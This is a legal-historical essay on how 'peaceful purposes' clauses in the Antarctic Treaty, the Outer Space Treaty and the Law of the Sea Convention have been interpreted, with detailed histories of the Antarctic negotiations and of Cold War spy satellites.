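# Peaceful purposes clauses and military activity in the Antarctic, outer space and seabed treaties, and what such a clause would do in an AI treaty

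## What a peaceful purposes clause is

A peaceful purposes clause is a treaty provision that reserves a place, an object or an activity for peaceful use, usually without defining "peaceful". The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 all contain such clauses. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 grew out of the same debates, but it works by naming the weapons it forbids. States have argued for more than sixty years over what "peaceful purposes" means, and the same argument would arise over an artificial intelligence treaty that used the phrase.

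Military personnel work in Antarctica, spy satellites circle the Earth and warships train on the high seas, yet treaties dedicate all three places, in one form or another, to peaceful purposes. Differences in wording partly explain this. The Antarctic Treaty expressly allows military personnel to support science and other peaceful work. The Outer Space Treaty applies the phrase in a binding article only to the Moon and other celestial bodies; for the space in between, where satellites fly, the phrase appears only in the preamble. The Law of the Sea Convention uses the phrase without specifying what it means, as *Peaceful Purposes Reservation in the Law of the Sea Convention* (Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2023) points out. But most of the difficulty comes from the word "peaceful", which governments interpret in two incompatible ways.

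### Two readings and a specific ban

The non-military reading of "peaceful" excludes all military activity except what the treaty expressly allows. The result is demilitarization, which means no military forces, installations or activities in the area. Ecuador argued for this reading in the law of the sea negotiations of 1973–1982, and several developing states shared its view.

The non-aggressive reading prohibits far less. It excludes only the threat or use of force that the UN Charter already forbids, so the routine operations of a navy or a military satellite operator can count as peaceful. Persoz (2023), in *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation*, traces how opinion in space law shifted towards this reading. Many early space lawyers took "peaceful" to mean "non-military", but recent scholarship mostly prefers "non-aggressive", based on what states do.

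Drafters can also avoid the word "peaceful" and write a specific ban, which names the forbidden object or act, such as placing nuclear weapons in orbit. A specific ban leaves much less to argue about, but anything the drafters leave off the list looks lawful. Grunert (2021), in *The “Peaceful Use” of Outer Space?*, concludes that the Outer Space Treaty permits conventional weapons in orbit because it rules out only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there. Grunert is a US Air Force lawyer writing in a personal capacity, but critics of military space activity accept the same reasoning. Kilibarda (2016), in *Space law revisited (1/3)*, argues for a more pacifist reading of space law and still accepts that specific prohibitions are evidence against a general one.

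The three approaches give different results for military satellites. The non-military reading prohibits a satellite that photographs missile bases for an army, the non-aggressive reading permits it, and a ban on nuclear weapons does not cover it. The results are the same for a satellite carrying a conventional missile, provided its owner neither fires the missile nor threatens anyone with it. The nuclear ban prohibits a satellite carrying a nuclear warhead even if its owner makes no explicit threat, whereas under the non-aggressive reading a lawyer would first have to prove that the warhead's presence in orbit amounts to a threat of force. A specific ban can therefore be stricter than a peaceful purposes clause on the weapons it names, but it does not restrict anything else.

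### The Charter rules on force

The non-aggressive reading takes its meaning from the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that binds almost every state. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". This right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state that exercises it must report to the Council immediately.

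These rules do not restrict most of the daily work of armed forces. Because a state may defend itself, it may also keep an army, train it and watch its neighbours. If "peaceful" means only compliance with Articles 2(4) and 51, patrols, exercises and reconnaissance are peaceful unless they become a threat or an attack.

The non-aggressive reading seems to make a peaceful purposes clause redundant, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter already applies to UN members at sea and in orbit. Lawyers generally presume that treaty words have some effect, and Persoz regards this reading as emptying the principle of its substance because it adds nothing to Article 2(4). Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho report that some law of the sea scholars treat the clause as a statement of policy, which gives it a modest effect. They also identify a practical benefit of repeating the rule. The compulsory courts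 of the Law of the Sea Convention can rule only on the convention itself, so including a rule against force in its text lets them rule on uses of force that would otherwise be outside their jurisdiction.

A less obvious weakness of reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" is that it imports every dispute about the UN Charter. States disagree about what counts as force and how early a threatened state may strike. In the Charter's first decades, most governments and scholars held that Article 51 ruled out self-defence before an attack. A minority defended an older customary right, limited to cases of instant and overwhelming necessity that leave no choice of means and no moment for deliberation. The same dispute now arises in orbit. France's 2019 space defence strategy envisaged lasers on satellites for use against objects that come too close, under the name "active defence". Persoz objects that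 a close approach is an unfriendly act but not automatically an armed attack. Two governments could therefore agree that "peaceful" means "non-aggressive" and still disagree about whether using such a laser is peaceful.

### How treaty words get their meaning

The rules for settling such a question come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, and they also apply as customary law to states outside it. Article 31 requires treaties to be interpreted in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of their terms in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Lawyers weigh these elements together. Villiger's *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2009) sets out and annotates the article's text.

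Some of these elements help more than others in interpreting "peaceful". Ordinary meaning settles little, because in everyday English the word can mean "not warlike" or, more loosely, "not military". Context, which includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble and any annexes, helps more, and it explains why the same phrase need not mean the same thing in every treaty. Supporters of the non-aggressive reading at sea rely on Article 301 of the Law of the Sea Convention, which is titled "peaceful uses of the seas" and repeats the Charter's rule on force. They refuse to apply the stricter Antarctic meaning to the sea because it belongs to a different text. Object and purpose are almost no help. As Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho note, the Law of the Sea Convention aims to promote peaceful uses of the oceans, which does not explain what a peaceful use is.

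Under Article 31, an interpreter must also consider subsequent practice, which is what the parties do under a treaty after they make it, when that conduct shows their agreement about its meaning. The fullest official guide is the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), a resolution whose annex contains conclusions by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law. The conclusions are fairly strict about what counts as agreement, requiring a shared understanding that the parties are aware of and accept. Clear, specific and repeated conduct weighs more than isolated or ambiguous acts. Silence may amount to acceptance, but only "when the circumstances call for some reaction". Conduct that shows the view of one state or a few, without general agreement, can still be considered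 under Article 32 as a supplementary means of interpretation, which ranks lower.

One of these conclusions presumes that parties who act under a treaty mean to interpret it, and adds that states have not generally recognized a power to amend a treaty through practice alone. If "peaceful" in a peaceful purposes clause plainly meant "non-military" when the treaty was made, a state that later cited decades of military activity would appear to be trying to rewrite the clause. If the word's meaning was open from the start, the same activity counts as clarifying it. Much of the dispute over outer space is about whether military activity there has clarified the word or changed its meaning.

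The negotiating record ranks last. Article 32 lets an interpreter use a treaty's preparatory work and the circumstances of its conclusion to confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31. The record can determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, attribute this caution to the common view that such records are often incomplete and misleading. The records of two space treaties are incomplete in this way. The United States and the Soviet Union did most of their bargaining over the Outer Space Treaty behind closed doors, and no records exist for the working group that negotiated the Moon Agreement of 1979, according to Persoz.

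### Practice where no court decides

In a domestic dispute a judge would eventually choose between the readings, but in international law this rarely happens. Article 33 of the UN Charter lets the parties to a dispute settle it by "peaceful means of their own choice", and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the Outer Space Treaty forces a party into court. The Law of the Sea Convention has compulsory procedures, but it lets states exclude disputes about military activities. *American Security and Law of the Sea*, an article on the US position, lists an American understanding that the United States alone decides which of its acts at sea are military and therefore exempt.

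Without a judge to interpret the clause, states' conduct determines its meaning in practice. A government launches a satellite or sends a destroyer, and other governments protest, do the same or stay silent. After twenty years, their reactions are the best evidence of what the parties think the clause means. This favours states with the means to act, since a country without satellites can object to what others do but cannot establish a rival practice.

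Persoz would discount such evidence. In a security dilemma, where one state's precautions make its rivals feel less safe, a permissive reading can spread without persuading anybody. Once a powerful state allows itself military satellites, its rivals adopt the same reading to avoid falling behind. Silence also proves little, because a foreign ministry may say nothing when it lacks interest, knowledge or staff. The criticism of silence is strong, and the International Law Commission's test allows for it. The proposal to give less weight to practice with a security motive is harder to apply, because almost everything states do with their armed forces has such a motive. Applying it consistently would remove most of the relevant evidence.

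State practice can also support a stricter reading of a clause. Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho show that claims to restrict foreign military activities have multiplied since 1982 in the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea out to 200 nautical miles in which the coastal state controls resources. The naval powers rely on the negotiating history, while their opponents can cite what states have done since.

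### Militarization, weaponization and dual-use equipment

Militarization is any military use of a domain. Weaponization is narrower and means putting weapons there or using the domain to attack. The first successful American spy satellite militarized space in 1960 without weaponizing it, whereas the lasers in France's 2019 strategy would do both. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms, and Kilibarda suggests that "militarization" may need to be defined before "peaceful" is. In *Peaceful Purposes*, a set of short commentaries from the International Institute of Space Law, Cesari, Blount and Salmeri treat the whole dispute over the norm as one about whether "peaceful" means "demilitarized" or "de-weaponized".

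Some uses are hard to classify as peaceful or not. A navigation satellite that guides a bomb carries no weapon, but the attack depends on it. Kilibarda warns pacifist lawyers against outlawing this use, because better guidance can reduce civilian deaths.

The navigation satellite is also dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends, as some equipment, data and software do. This has been a problem since the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. American officials took the launch as proof that the Soviets had a missile that could carry a nuclear bomb to the United States. They overestimated what it demonstrated, but the inference was natural, since rockets lift satellites and warheads in the same way. Five years later Senator Albert Gore Sr., speaking for the United States, told a UN committee that there was "no workable dividing-line between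 military and non-military uses of space". The statement served American interests, since the country had reconnaissance satellites to protect, but it also described a real difficulty for the non-military reading, which depends on some such line.

The *McGill Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space* (Jakhu and Freeland, 2022) contains a rule for judging whether a space activity is military, published as the consensus of an international group of experts. The answer depends on the activity's actors, aims and effects, taken into account "as appropriate". These criteria can conflict. An air force crew that gathers weather data for scientists is a military actor with a civilian aim, while a company that sells satellite images to an army is a civilian actor whose work has military effects. The rule does not rank the criteria, so a government can usually find one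 that suits its case.

### Words left undefined on purpose

Defining "peaceful" in the treaty would be simpler, and states have tried, but negotiators have chosen to leave a definition out. Hungary asked for one during the negotiation of the Outer Space Treaty, but the treaty contains none. At the Law of the Sea conference, ten states proposed a paragraph to clarify the clause on the high seas. The conference rejected it there and later used its content for Article 301, the general article that repeats the UN Charter's rule on force.

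An undefined word lets governments sign the same text while each keeps its own reading, and it stops one hard question from blocking agreement on everything else. It also keeps options open when nobody can yet judge their value. The clearest evidence of such calculation is a 1959 American space policy, quoted by Grunert, which ordered a study of the expression "peaceful uses of outer space" to define it "in a manner that would best serve the interests" of the United States. The policy noted that peaceful use did not necessarily exclude military applications. It records one government's intentions, eight years before the Outer Space Treaty. The other negotiators' motive is inferred from the definitions they declined. Weaker states had their own reason to accept loose wording, since, as Persoz observes, the treaty at least secured some limits in the middle of a superpower arms race.

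Those who later tried to fill the gap faced the same choice. After six years of work, the McGill experts produced a rule on peaceful purposes that does not define "peaceful". Anthony Phan, in the *American University International Law Review*, proposes a definition for the UN General Assembly to adopt. It begins with "non-hostile and non-aggressive activities", which resembles the American position, but then gives the deployment of conventional weapons as an example of the threat or use of force. Grunert reads the Outer Space Treaty as allowing that deployment in orbit. If the space powers accepted Phan's definition, they would give up a freedom they keep while "peaceful" remains undefined.

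## Antarctica, 1958–1961: soldiers allowed, military measures banned

The International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of joint research that ran until the end of 1958, spread scientific stations across Antarctica. Seven of the twelve countries working there claimed parts of the continent: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. Britain's claim overlapped with those of Argentina and Chile. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of these claims and made none of their own, though both kept the option of making one later. By October 1959, three of the four active Soviet stations stood on land that Australia claimed, according to Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*. The United States worried that the Soviet Union would build up a military presence once the programme ended, the historian Ryan Musto writes in Americas Quarterly's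 *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions*.

Few governments wanted Antarctica for war. Beck argues in *Fifty years on* that the powers mainly wished to deny the continent to their rivals, and that its military value lay in what might happen there one day. They therefore gave up little by banning military activity, provided that the ban did not also stop their research, which depended on armed forces for transport and supplies. Reynolds (1963), in *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*, describes a US naval expedition that sailed in 1838 with orders to advance science. By January 1958 the US Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, in territory claimed by New Zealand. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, feared the United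 States might be "building a house on someone else's lot".

### The American condition

Two weeks later Paul Daniels, who handled Antarctica for the State Department, described his plan to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) shows that the plan already included an exemption for soldiers. No participating country would carry out "direct military activities", but operations like those under way would continue, even though American military units ran them. Burke wanted a more careful definition of "demilitarization", since airfields "can be readily converted to military use". General Eddleman suggested banning the use of Antarctica for "purely military purposes" and calling this "non-militarization", and Daniels agreed that this would probably be better.

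In May 1958, President Eisenhower invited the other eleven governments to negotiate. An American draft clause allowed the use of military personnel for peaceful scientific purposes. Over lunch at the Soviet embassy on 11 May 1959, Daniels told Ambassador Mikhail Menshikov that Washington was thinking of shortening the phrase to "peaceful purposes", without limiting it to scientific research. Menshikov said that this seemed "new". Daniels denied that it was, and said soldiers might be useful as inspectors who checked that others were keeping the treaty. According to Daniels's own record, the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), the ambassador "gave no evidence of disagreement". Besides inspection, the shorter phrase covered rescue, construction and transport for anyone with a peaceful reason to be in Antarctica.

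By the time the treaty conference opened in Washington in October, the United States would not sign a treaty without the exemption. The U.S. Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, which went to the US delegation with its instructions, lists the provisions that the treaty had to contain. The first is a peaceful purposes rule, understood to allow soldiers and military equipment in peaceful work. A paragraph expressly permitting such use appears on a second list, of provisions that the delegation should strongly support but could give up. The United States would therefore have accepted a peaceful purposes clause without that paragraph, as long as the clause did not exclude soldiers doing peaceful work. The final treaty included the paragraph but not compulsory jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice, which was also on the second list.

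It is unclear how hard the Soviet Union fought the exemption. A New Zealand newspaper editorial, *Antarctic Treaty* (1960), in the Papers Past archive, mentions "prolonged resistance by the Soviet Union". Yet Menshikov's reply was mild, and Daniels concluded that same week that the two governments still disagreed only about which other countries could join and how to settle disputes. Any long resistance had apparently ended five months before the conference.

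### Article I, phrase by phrase

The twelve governments signed the treaty on 1 December 1959, and it entered into force on 23 June 1961. Article I, as printed in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), begins "Antarctica shall be used for peaceful purposes only," without specifying who must comply. Warren Reynolds, who had worked on Daniels's staff, said in an oral history (ADST, *Dr. Warren H. Reynolds*, 2003) that this impersonal wording made the treaty apply even to countries that never signed. He overstated the effect, because a treaty cannot bind outsiders without their consent. The wording does mean that a party must answer for its contractors and scientists under the same rule as its military officers.

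The next sentence prohibits, "inter alia", any "measures of a military nature". *Inter alia* is Latin for "among other things", so an act can break the general rule without being military. For example, a civilian agency would break it by driving a rival's scientists out of their station by force. Su (2010) notes in *The 'Peaceful Purposes' Principle in Antarctica* that the words "inter alia" and "such as" make the list that follows illustrative rather than exhaustive. A government therefore cannot defend a new kind of military activity simply by showing that the drafters left it off the list, as it can under a ban on specific activities.

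The treaty does not define "measures of a military nature", but it gives three examples: establishing "military bases and fortifications", carrying out "military maneuvers" and testing "any type of weapons". Weapons tests are the clearest example. The wording does not limit the ban to armies, so a missile test by a private company is just as unlawful. Bases are the least clear, because the phrase "military bases" does not explain what makes a base military.

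The second paragraph of Article I lets governments use soldiers and military equipment for science "or for any other peaceful purpose". A station is not a military base merely because soldiers live in it, and Su points out that the article sets no limit on their share of the staff.

In Antarctica, whether an activity is lawful depends on its purpose. An air force crew may fly a drilling team to the ice sheet but may not use the same aircraft to rehearse a parachute assault. Hiring civilian pilots for the rehearsal would not make it lawful. The use of military personnel or aircraft is at most a reason to examine the purpose. Under the McGill experts' rule for outer space, by contrast, lawfulness depends on an activity's actors, aims and effects, with no ranking among them.

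This is the non-military reading written into a treaty, and it is stricter than the ban on "purely military" use that Eddleman proposed in 1958. His ban would permit a runway that an air force had built partly for research and partly for its war plans, which "peaceful purposes only" would seem to rule out. But "only" has to refer to the purposes a government actually has, rather than every possible use, since any runway might one day serve a war.

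### Why nuclear explosions have their own article

A rule based on purpose could allow some nuclear explosions. Article I bans weapons tests, but a blast meant to open up a mineral deposit could pass as peaceful. In 1959 the American government hoped that "peaceful nuclear explosions" would have uses in science and industry. Four days into the conference, Argentina proposed a ban on all nuclear explosions, citing the danger of fallout. Musto reports that the United States objected because such explosions might one day help realize Antarctica's scientific potential, and that the other southern delegations sympathized with Argentina.

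On 3 November the conference debated a compromise from Australia and Argentina. It would have let a country carry out non-military nuclear detonations and dispose of nuclear waste after notifying and consulting the other parties. Herman Phleger, the head of the US delegation, reported the reactions to Washington in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. Argentina still preferred a total ban and offered the compromise as a fallback. New Zealand ranked a total ban first among four options. The Soviet Union wanted to delete the exception, which it thought would undermine Article I and complicate inspection, but it could also accept a treaty with no article on the subject.

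The Soviet argument about inspection was a good one, because an inspector who finds a nuclear device at the bottom of a shaft cannot tell what it is for. Its owner will learn something about the device from the explosion whatever the stated purpose, and the purpose does not affect the fallout either.

Article V as adopted prohibits "any nuclear explosions in Antarctica", whatever their purpose, and the disposal of radioactive waste there. In Musto's account, the United States gave way partly because it had larger reasons to want a treaty: a propaganda victory, a continent without Soviet missiles, and a way to stop communist China from gaining an unregulated foothold. These rules could change under the article's second paragraph. If all the countries entitled to take part in the treaty's regular meetings join a later agreement on nuclear energy, including explosions, the rules of that agreement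 apply in Antarctica.

The treaty does not ban reactors. The United States ran one at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972, and it contaminated more than 12,000 tons of soil, which the Americans shipped home for burial. Article I allowed the reactor because its purpose was peaceful, and Article V does not mention reactors.

### Soldiers at work since 1961

Operation Deep Freeze, the U.S. military mission that supplies American research in Antarctica, began before the treaty and continues under it. *Pacific Fleet Commander's travel to New Zealand and Antarctica, Feb. 10-15* (U.S. Pacific Fleet, 2026) describes a mission with personnel from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Coast Guard, whose tasks include airlift, sealift, cargo handling and emergency response. In February 2026 a naval construction detachment was building a permanent pier at McMurdo to replace ice piers. Ships bring in 80 per cent of the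 research stations' essential supplies.

Burke's remark about airfields applies to the pier too. It could presumably berth a warship, but it is lawful because its purpose is to supply research stations. The Pacific Fleet also says the troops work "to safeguard national security interests" by keeping the continent peaceful. Article I bans military measures in Antarctica, but it does not forbid a government to have security interests there. The United States wanted the treaty partly to keep Soviet weapons out.

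Chile and Argentina go further and let their armed forces run stations. Su (2010) names Chile's O'Higgins and Argentina's Esperanza as army-run stations. Soviet commentators remarked on the number of American servicemen per scientist, but the treaty sets no limit on that ratio. The parties must give each other advance notice of military personnel, and military involvement on this scale has gone on openly for decades. This subsequent practice is good evidence that the parties do not regard a station as a "military base" just because the armed forces run it.

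In 1965 an Argentine army party under Colonel Jorge Leal travelled overland to the South Pole in an expedition named Operation 90. Argentina claims a sector that narrows to a point at the Pole, and the march was partly a display of presence there. Such a display is not science, but it is not obviously a military measure either. The soldiers were probably not on manoeuvres, since they were taking a flag to the Pole rather than practising to fight on the ice. The treaty covers the political motive separately, in Article IV, under which nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support a territorial claim. The march therefore could not strengthen Argentina's legal position.

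Prestige motivated others as well. Beck quotes an American official, Henry Dater, who wrote in July 1959 that national prestige was committed in Antarctica and that science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out". If "peaceful purposes" required purely scientific motives, few national programmes would qualify.

### Training, warships and defence research

Whether cold-weather training is allowed depends largely on its purpose. Troops who practise crevasse rescue so that they can support a research expedition are preparing for peaceful work. If an army sends the same troops to the same glacier to prepare for winter warfare, the exercise is a measure of a military nature, and a large one starts to look like a manoeuvre. A visitor might see no difference between the two courses unless the second included weapons or a mock enemy. Soldiers also take the skills they learned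 on the first course back to their regiments, which the treaty cannot prevent.

What armed ships may do depends more on their location than on their purpose. The treaty applies south of 60 degrees south, including the ice shelves, but Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas there. Keeping the high seas out of the treaty was another item on the American list of October 1959. Su concludes that the rules are strict on land and ice but looser at sea, where the non-aggressive reading prevails and allows at least manoeuvres and tests of conventional weapons. On this view, a navy may hold gunnery practice well out in the Southern Ocean but may not hold a marine exercise on an ice shelf.

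The boundary between the regimes is uncertain close to shore. A country that claims part of Antarctica can argue that its coast has a territorial sea, which would not be high seas, while a country that recognizes no claims can treat the water as high seas right up to the ice. Article IV leaves the claims unresolved, so the treaty does not settle exactly where its ban on manoeuvres stops.

In 2019 the ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, revealed that the Australian Defence Force wanted to deploy military technology in Antarctica, which caused a public argument. An article in The Conversation argued that the treaty regulates acts rather than technology, and that dual-use equipment is lawful when it supports science or another peaceful purpose. It said that military exercises would breach the treaty, as would using military equipment for "belligerent purposes". The article acknowledged that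 nobody has tested where the use of modern technology would break the treaty.

The article is right about equipment, but "belligerent" sets the threshold too high. Article I bans building a fortification and testing a rifle, though neither is a belligerent act. A defence force that installed a sensor only to improve its own targeting would struggle to call that purpose peaceful, even if it never threatened anyone.

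Research that a defence ministry pays for is harder to judge, because "purpose" could mean the immediate aim of the work or the eventual use of the results. Su is not convinced that the treaty forbids research whose results an army may later use. Naval officers have directed Antarctic research programmes, and outsiders can rarely verify a researcher's intent. The French text, which is as authoritative as the English, gives this view modest support. Where the English reserves Antarctica for peaceful "purposes", the French permits only peaceful "activities", and measuring ice is a peaceful activity whoever uses the measurements. However, the second paragraph of the French text does refer to a peaceful end. The safest conclusion is that research of military value is lawful unless the work in Antarctica becomes a weapons test.

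### Does the exemption swallow the rule?

Critics raised this charge before the treaty took effect. During the US Senate's hearings in June 1960, opponents feared that allowing soldiers and equipment for peaceful work would make the ban on military activity easier to evade. The New Zealand editorial replied that the United States itself had asked for the permission. This was a weak reply, because a clause can suit the government that proposed it and still be easy to abuse.

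Sam Bateman, an Australian maritime security scholar, made a different version of the charge in *Is Antarctica demilitarised?* (2013), which Bergin edited. Bateman worries less about soldiers doing civilian work than about scientists and private contractors, who can carry out research for armed forces, including work with satellites. Bateman calls the duty to notify other parties of military personnel "rather meaningless" if it covers only people in uniform, and concludes that Antarctica is no longer demilitarized if "measures of a military nature" is interpreted broadly.

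The treaty's text offers a better defence than the editorial did. The exemption protects people and equipment only while their purpose is peaceful, and it protects none of the measures that the first paragraph bans, so an army engineer may build a laboratory but not a fort. Being civilians does not exempt Bateman's contractors either, because the ban applies to what they do. Their work can go unnoticed, however, and Bateman's proposal to report contractors engaged in essentially military work would help other governments find out about it without changing the rule.

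The purpose of an activity remains hard to prove. Any party that takes part in the treaty's regular meetings may inspect any station, but Su found that inspections up to 2010 had not looked into the intent behind research. Inspectors would see a fort, a large exercise or a missile test, and the exemption would not excuse it. They might not see a research contract signed in a distant defence ministry. The treaty has a good record partly because, as Beck describes, the powers wanted to keep one another out of Antarctica more than they wanted to use it for war. Article I has not yet had to restrain a major power that saw a large military advantage in breaking it.

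## Spy satellites become peaceful, 1955–1972

In space, unlike Antarctica, a large military advantage was at stake from the start. The United States wanted to see inside the Soviet Union, a closed country whose bombers and missiles it could not count. Hall (1992), in *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, describes President Eisenhower as preoccupied with the danger of a nuclear Pearl Harbor. Eisenhower knew from the Second World War that aerial photographs could give warning of an attack. But the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, recognizes every state's sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so American aircraft could not lawfully take the photographs without Soviet consent.

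Eisenhower asked for that consent at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955. Under his "Open Skies" proposal, the two countries would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as espionage. The Soviet Union would have given up more than the United States, since anyone could already learn a good deal about American forces from the press, while secrecy protected Soviet forces and hid their weaknesses.

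### A scientific satellite to open the way

Eisenhower's advisers were already working on a method that needed no consent. Early in 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had recommended launching a small scientific satellite that would fly above national airspace. According to Hall, the panel meant it to establish "freedom of space" in international law, so that military satellites could follow. *NSC 5520*, the National Security Council's satellite policy of May 1955, repeats the panel's advice to re-examine the law on this point in view of recent advances in weapons.

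The policy also recommended developing reconnaissance satellites, but the public announcement was about science. Eight days after the Geneva offer, Eisenhower's press secretary presented the satellite as an American contribution to the International Geophysical Year, the research programme that also set up stations across Antarctica (Hagerty 1955, *Statement by James C. Hagerty*). Historians still debate how much overflight mattered in this decision. The declassified papers show that it had real influence, though the scientists had good reasons of their own for wanting a satellite.

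The Soviet Union set the precedent for satellite overflight. Sputnik, launched on 4 October 1957, passed over country after country without permission, and no government protested. On 8 October, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Soviets might have done the United States a good turn by establishing freedom of space.

Sputnik also undermined a Soviet legal argument. Early in 1956 the United States had sent camera balloons across the Soviet Union under cover of weather research, and Soviet lawyers had replied that a state's sovereignty extends upwards without limit. If so, Sputnik had violated the sovereignty of every country beneath it. Soviet writers therefore looked for a theory that would make Sputnik lawful and space espionage illegal, according to an Air Force colonel's lecture on space law in NRO (1966). The National Reconnaissance Office, the agency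 in charge of American spy satellites, reviewed the lecture before delivery.

American lawyers were cautious too. In May 1958 Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that no nation had protested when the United States and the Soviet Union announced their satellites for the Geophysical Year. Becker inferred an "implied agreement", but only for that programme and only for satellites "designed for scientific purposes". He added that the United States recognized no upper limit to its sovereignty. The implied agreement would not have covered a spy satellite, so the government's public legal position did not yet support its secret plan.

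Meanwhile the UN General Assembly had begun to apply the word "peaceful" to space. A 1957 resolution, quoted in Maogoto's *The Military Ascent into Space*, asked only for a joint study of an inspection system to ensure that objects sent through space would be "exclusively for peaceful and scientific purposes". In December 1958 the Assembly recognized a common aim that states should use space "for peaceful purposes only". Neither resolution defined "peaceful", and neither was binding. In March 1958 the Soviet Union had proposed a ban on military uses of space, but had tied it to the removal of foreign military bases, which the United States would not accept.

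### Aircraft, satellites and the question of height

From 1956 the United States also sent the U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 70,000 feet, over Soviet territory. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot one down with a missile and put its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial. American officials defended the flights as necessary but did not seriously try to show that they were lawful. The UN Security Council refused to condemn the flights as aggression, and Eisenhower stopped them.

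At the Paris summit two weeks after the shootdown, President de Gaulle said that a Soviet satellite was passing over France. According to the American record, Khrushchev replied that he was complaining about aircraft, and that anyone was free to photograph the Soviet Union from a satellite.

The United States soon did so. On 19 August 1960, the day a Moscow court sentenced Powers, an American aircraft caught a capsule of film dropped by a satellite in the secret Corona programme. The film showed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. NRO (1965) counted 47 successful Corona flights in the first five years, with photographs that could show objects 10 to 20 feet across.

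The U-2 aircraft and the Corona satellites served the same purpose and often photographed the same places. Under the Antarctic Treaty, the purpose of an activity largely decides whether it is lawful, but over the Soviet Union the decisive fact was height. The U-2 flew in Soviet airspace, while the satellites, in the American view, flew above it. No treaty defined where airspace ended, but in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously declared outer space free for all states to explore and use "in conformity with international law". The Soviet Union voted for this, which made it hard to argue that satellites trespassed, though it could still argue that spying from them was an unlawful use of space.

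### The Soviet draft and the American answer

The Soviet Union made that argument in June 1962, in a draft declaration of principles for the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The draft appears in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962). In the draft's eighth paragraph, the Soviet Union called the use of satellites to collect intelligence in foreign territory "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space".

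The draft was narrower than the Soviet Union's talk of peaceful space suggested. It would have banned war propaganda as well as spying, but none of its nine paragraphs prohibited weapons in orbit, military communications or military navigation. In practice the Soviet Union was asking for a ban on spying, the military activity in which the United States was furthest ahead. Two other paragraphs would have suited Moscow. One limited space activities to states, which would have excluded private companies. The other required prior agreement for any measure that might hinder another country's peaceful use of space, and American officials saw this as a veto over their programme.

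President Kennedy had already raised this problem with his senior officials on 26 May 1962. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156*, he told them that the negotiations raised the question of what counted as "legitimate use of outer space", and in particular whether satellite reconnaissance did. The officials formed a committee to settle the American position.

Senator Albert Gore Sr. presented that position on 3 December 1962 to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. He said the United States believed that states should use outer space only for peaceful purposes, meaning non-aggressive and beneficial ones. Until general disarmament came about, he said, the test of a space activity should be whether it complied with the UN Charter and other legal obligations, not whether it was military. With this speech the United States publicly adopted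 the non-aggressive reading, from which Gore concluded that any nation might use satellites to observe and gather information.

Gore (1964), in *Developments in Space Law*, supported the position with an analogy to the sea. He argued that if any military purpose made a journey through international space unlawful, a warship could not sail the ocean "no matter how peaceful the mission might be". He also dismissed the Soviet complaint about "spies in the sky", on the grounds that looking into a country from outside its borders is common and a law against it would be impossible to enforce.

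The argument about looking across borders is the better of the two, because international law has never generally prohibited espionage from outside a state's territory. A Soviet trawler listening off the American coast was doing much the same as a Corona satellite. Gore's warship analogy depends on the law of space resembling the law of the sea, which he needed to prove. In 1962 no treaty reserved the high seas for peaceful purposes, so the lawfulness of warships there could not show what "peaceful purposes" would mean in orbit.

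Károly Csatorday of Hungary, a Soviet ally, replied to the American speech a day later and preferred Antarctica as the model. According to the summary in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1291st Meeting* (1962), he argued that the countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty knew the UN Charter already applied there, yet still reserved the continent for peaceful purposes. He concluded that the Charter alone was not an adequate safeguard against military use. This was an early form of the objection that the non-aggressive reading makes the clause redundant. His argument did not show that the word "peaceful" alone could demilitarize space, however, because the Antarctic Treaty also names military measures that it bans.

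Csatorday also complained that the United States had secretly launched up to twenty reconnaissance satellites, despite a voluntary promise to give full information about its launches. He said that if the United States claimed a right to spy on others, it had to accept that others could do the same. The United States could easily accept that, because reconnaissance satellites threatened Soviet secrecy much more than they threatened an open society.

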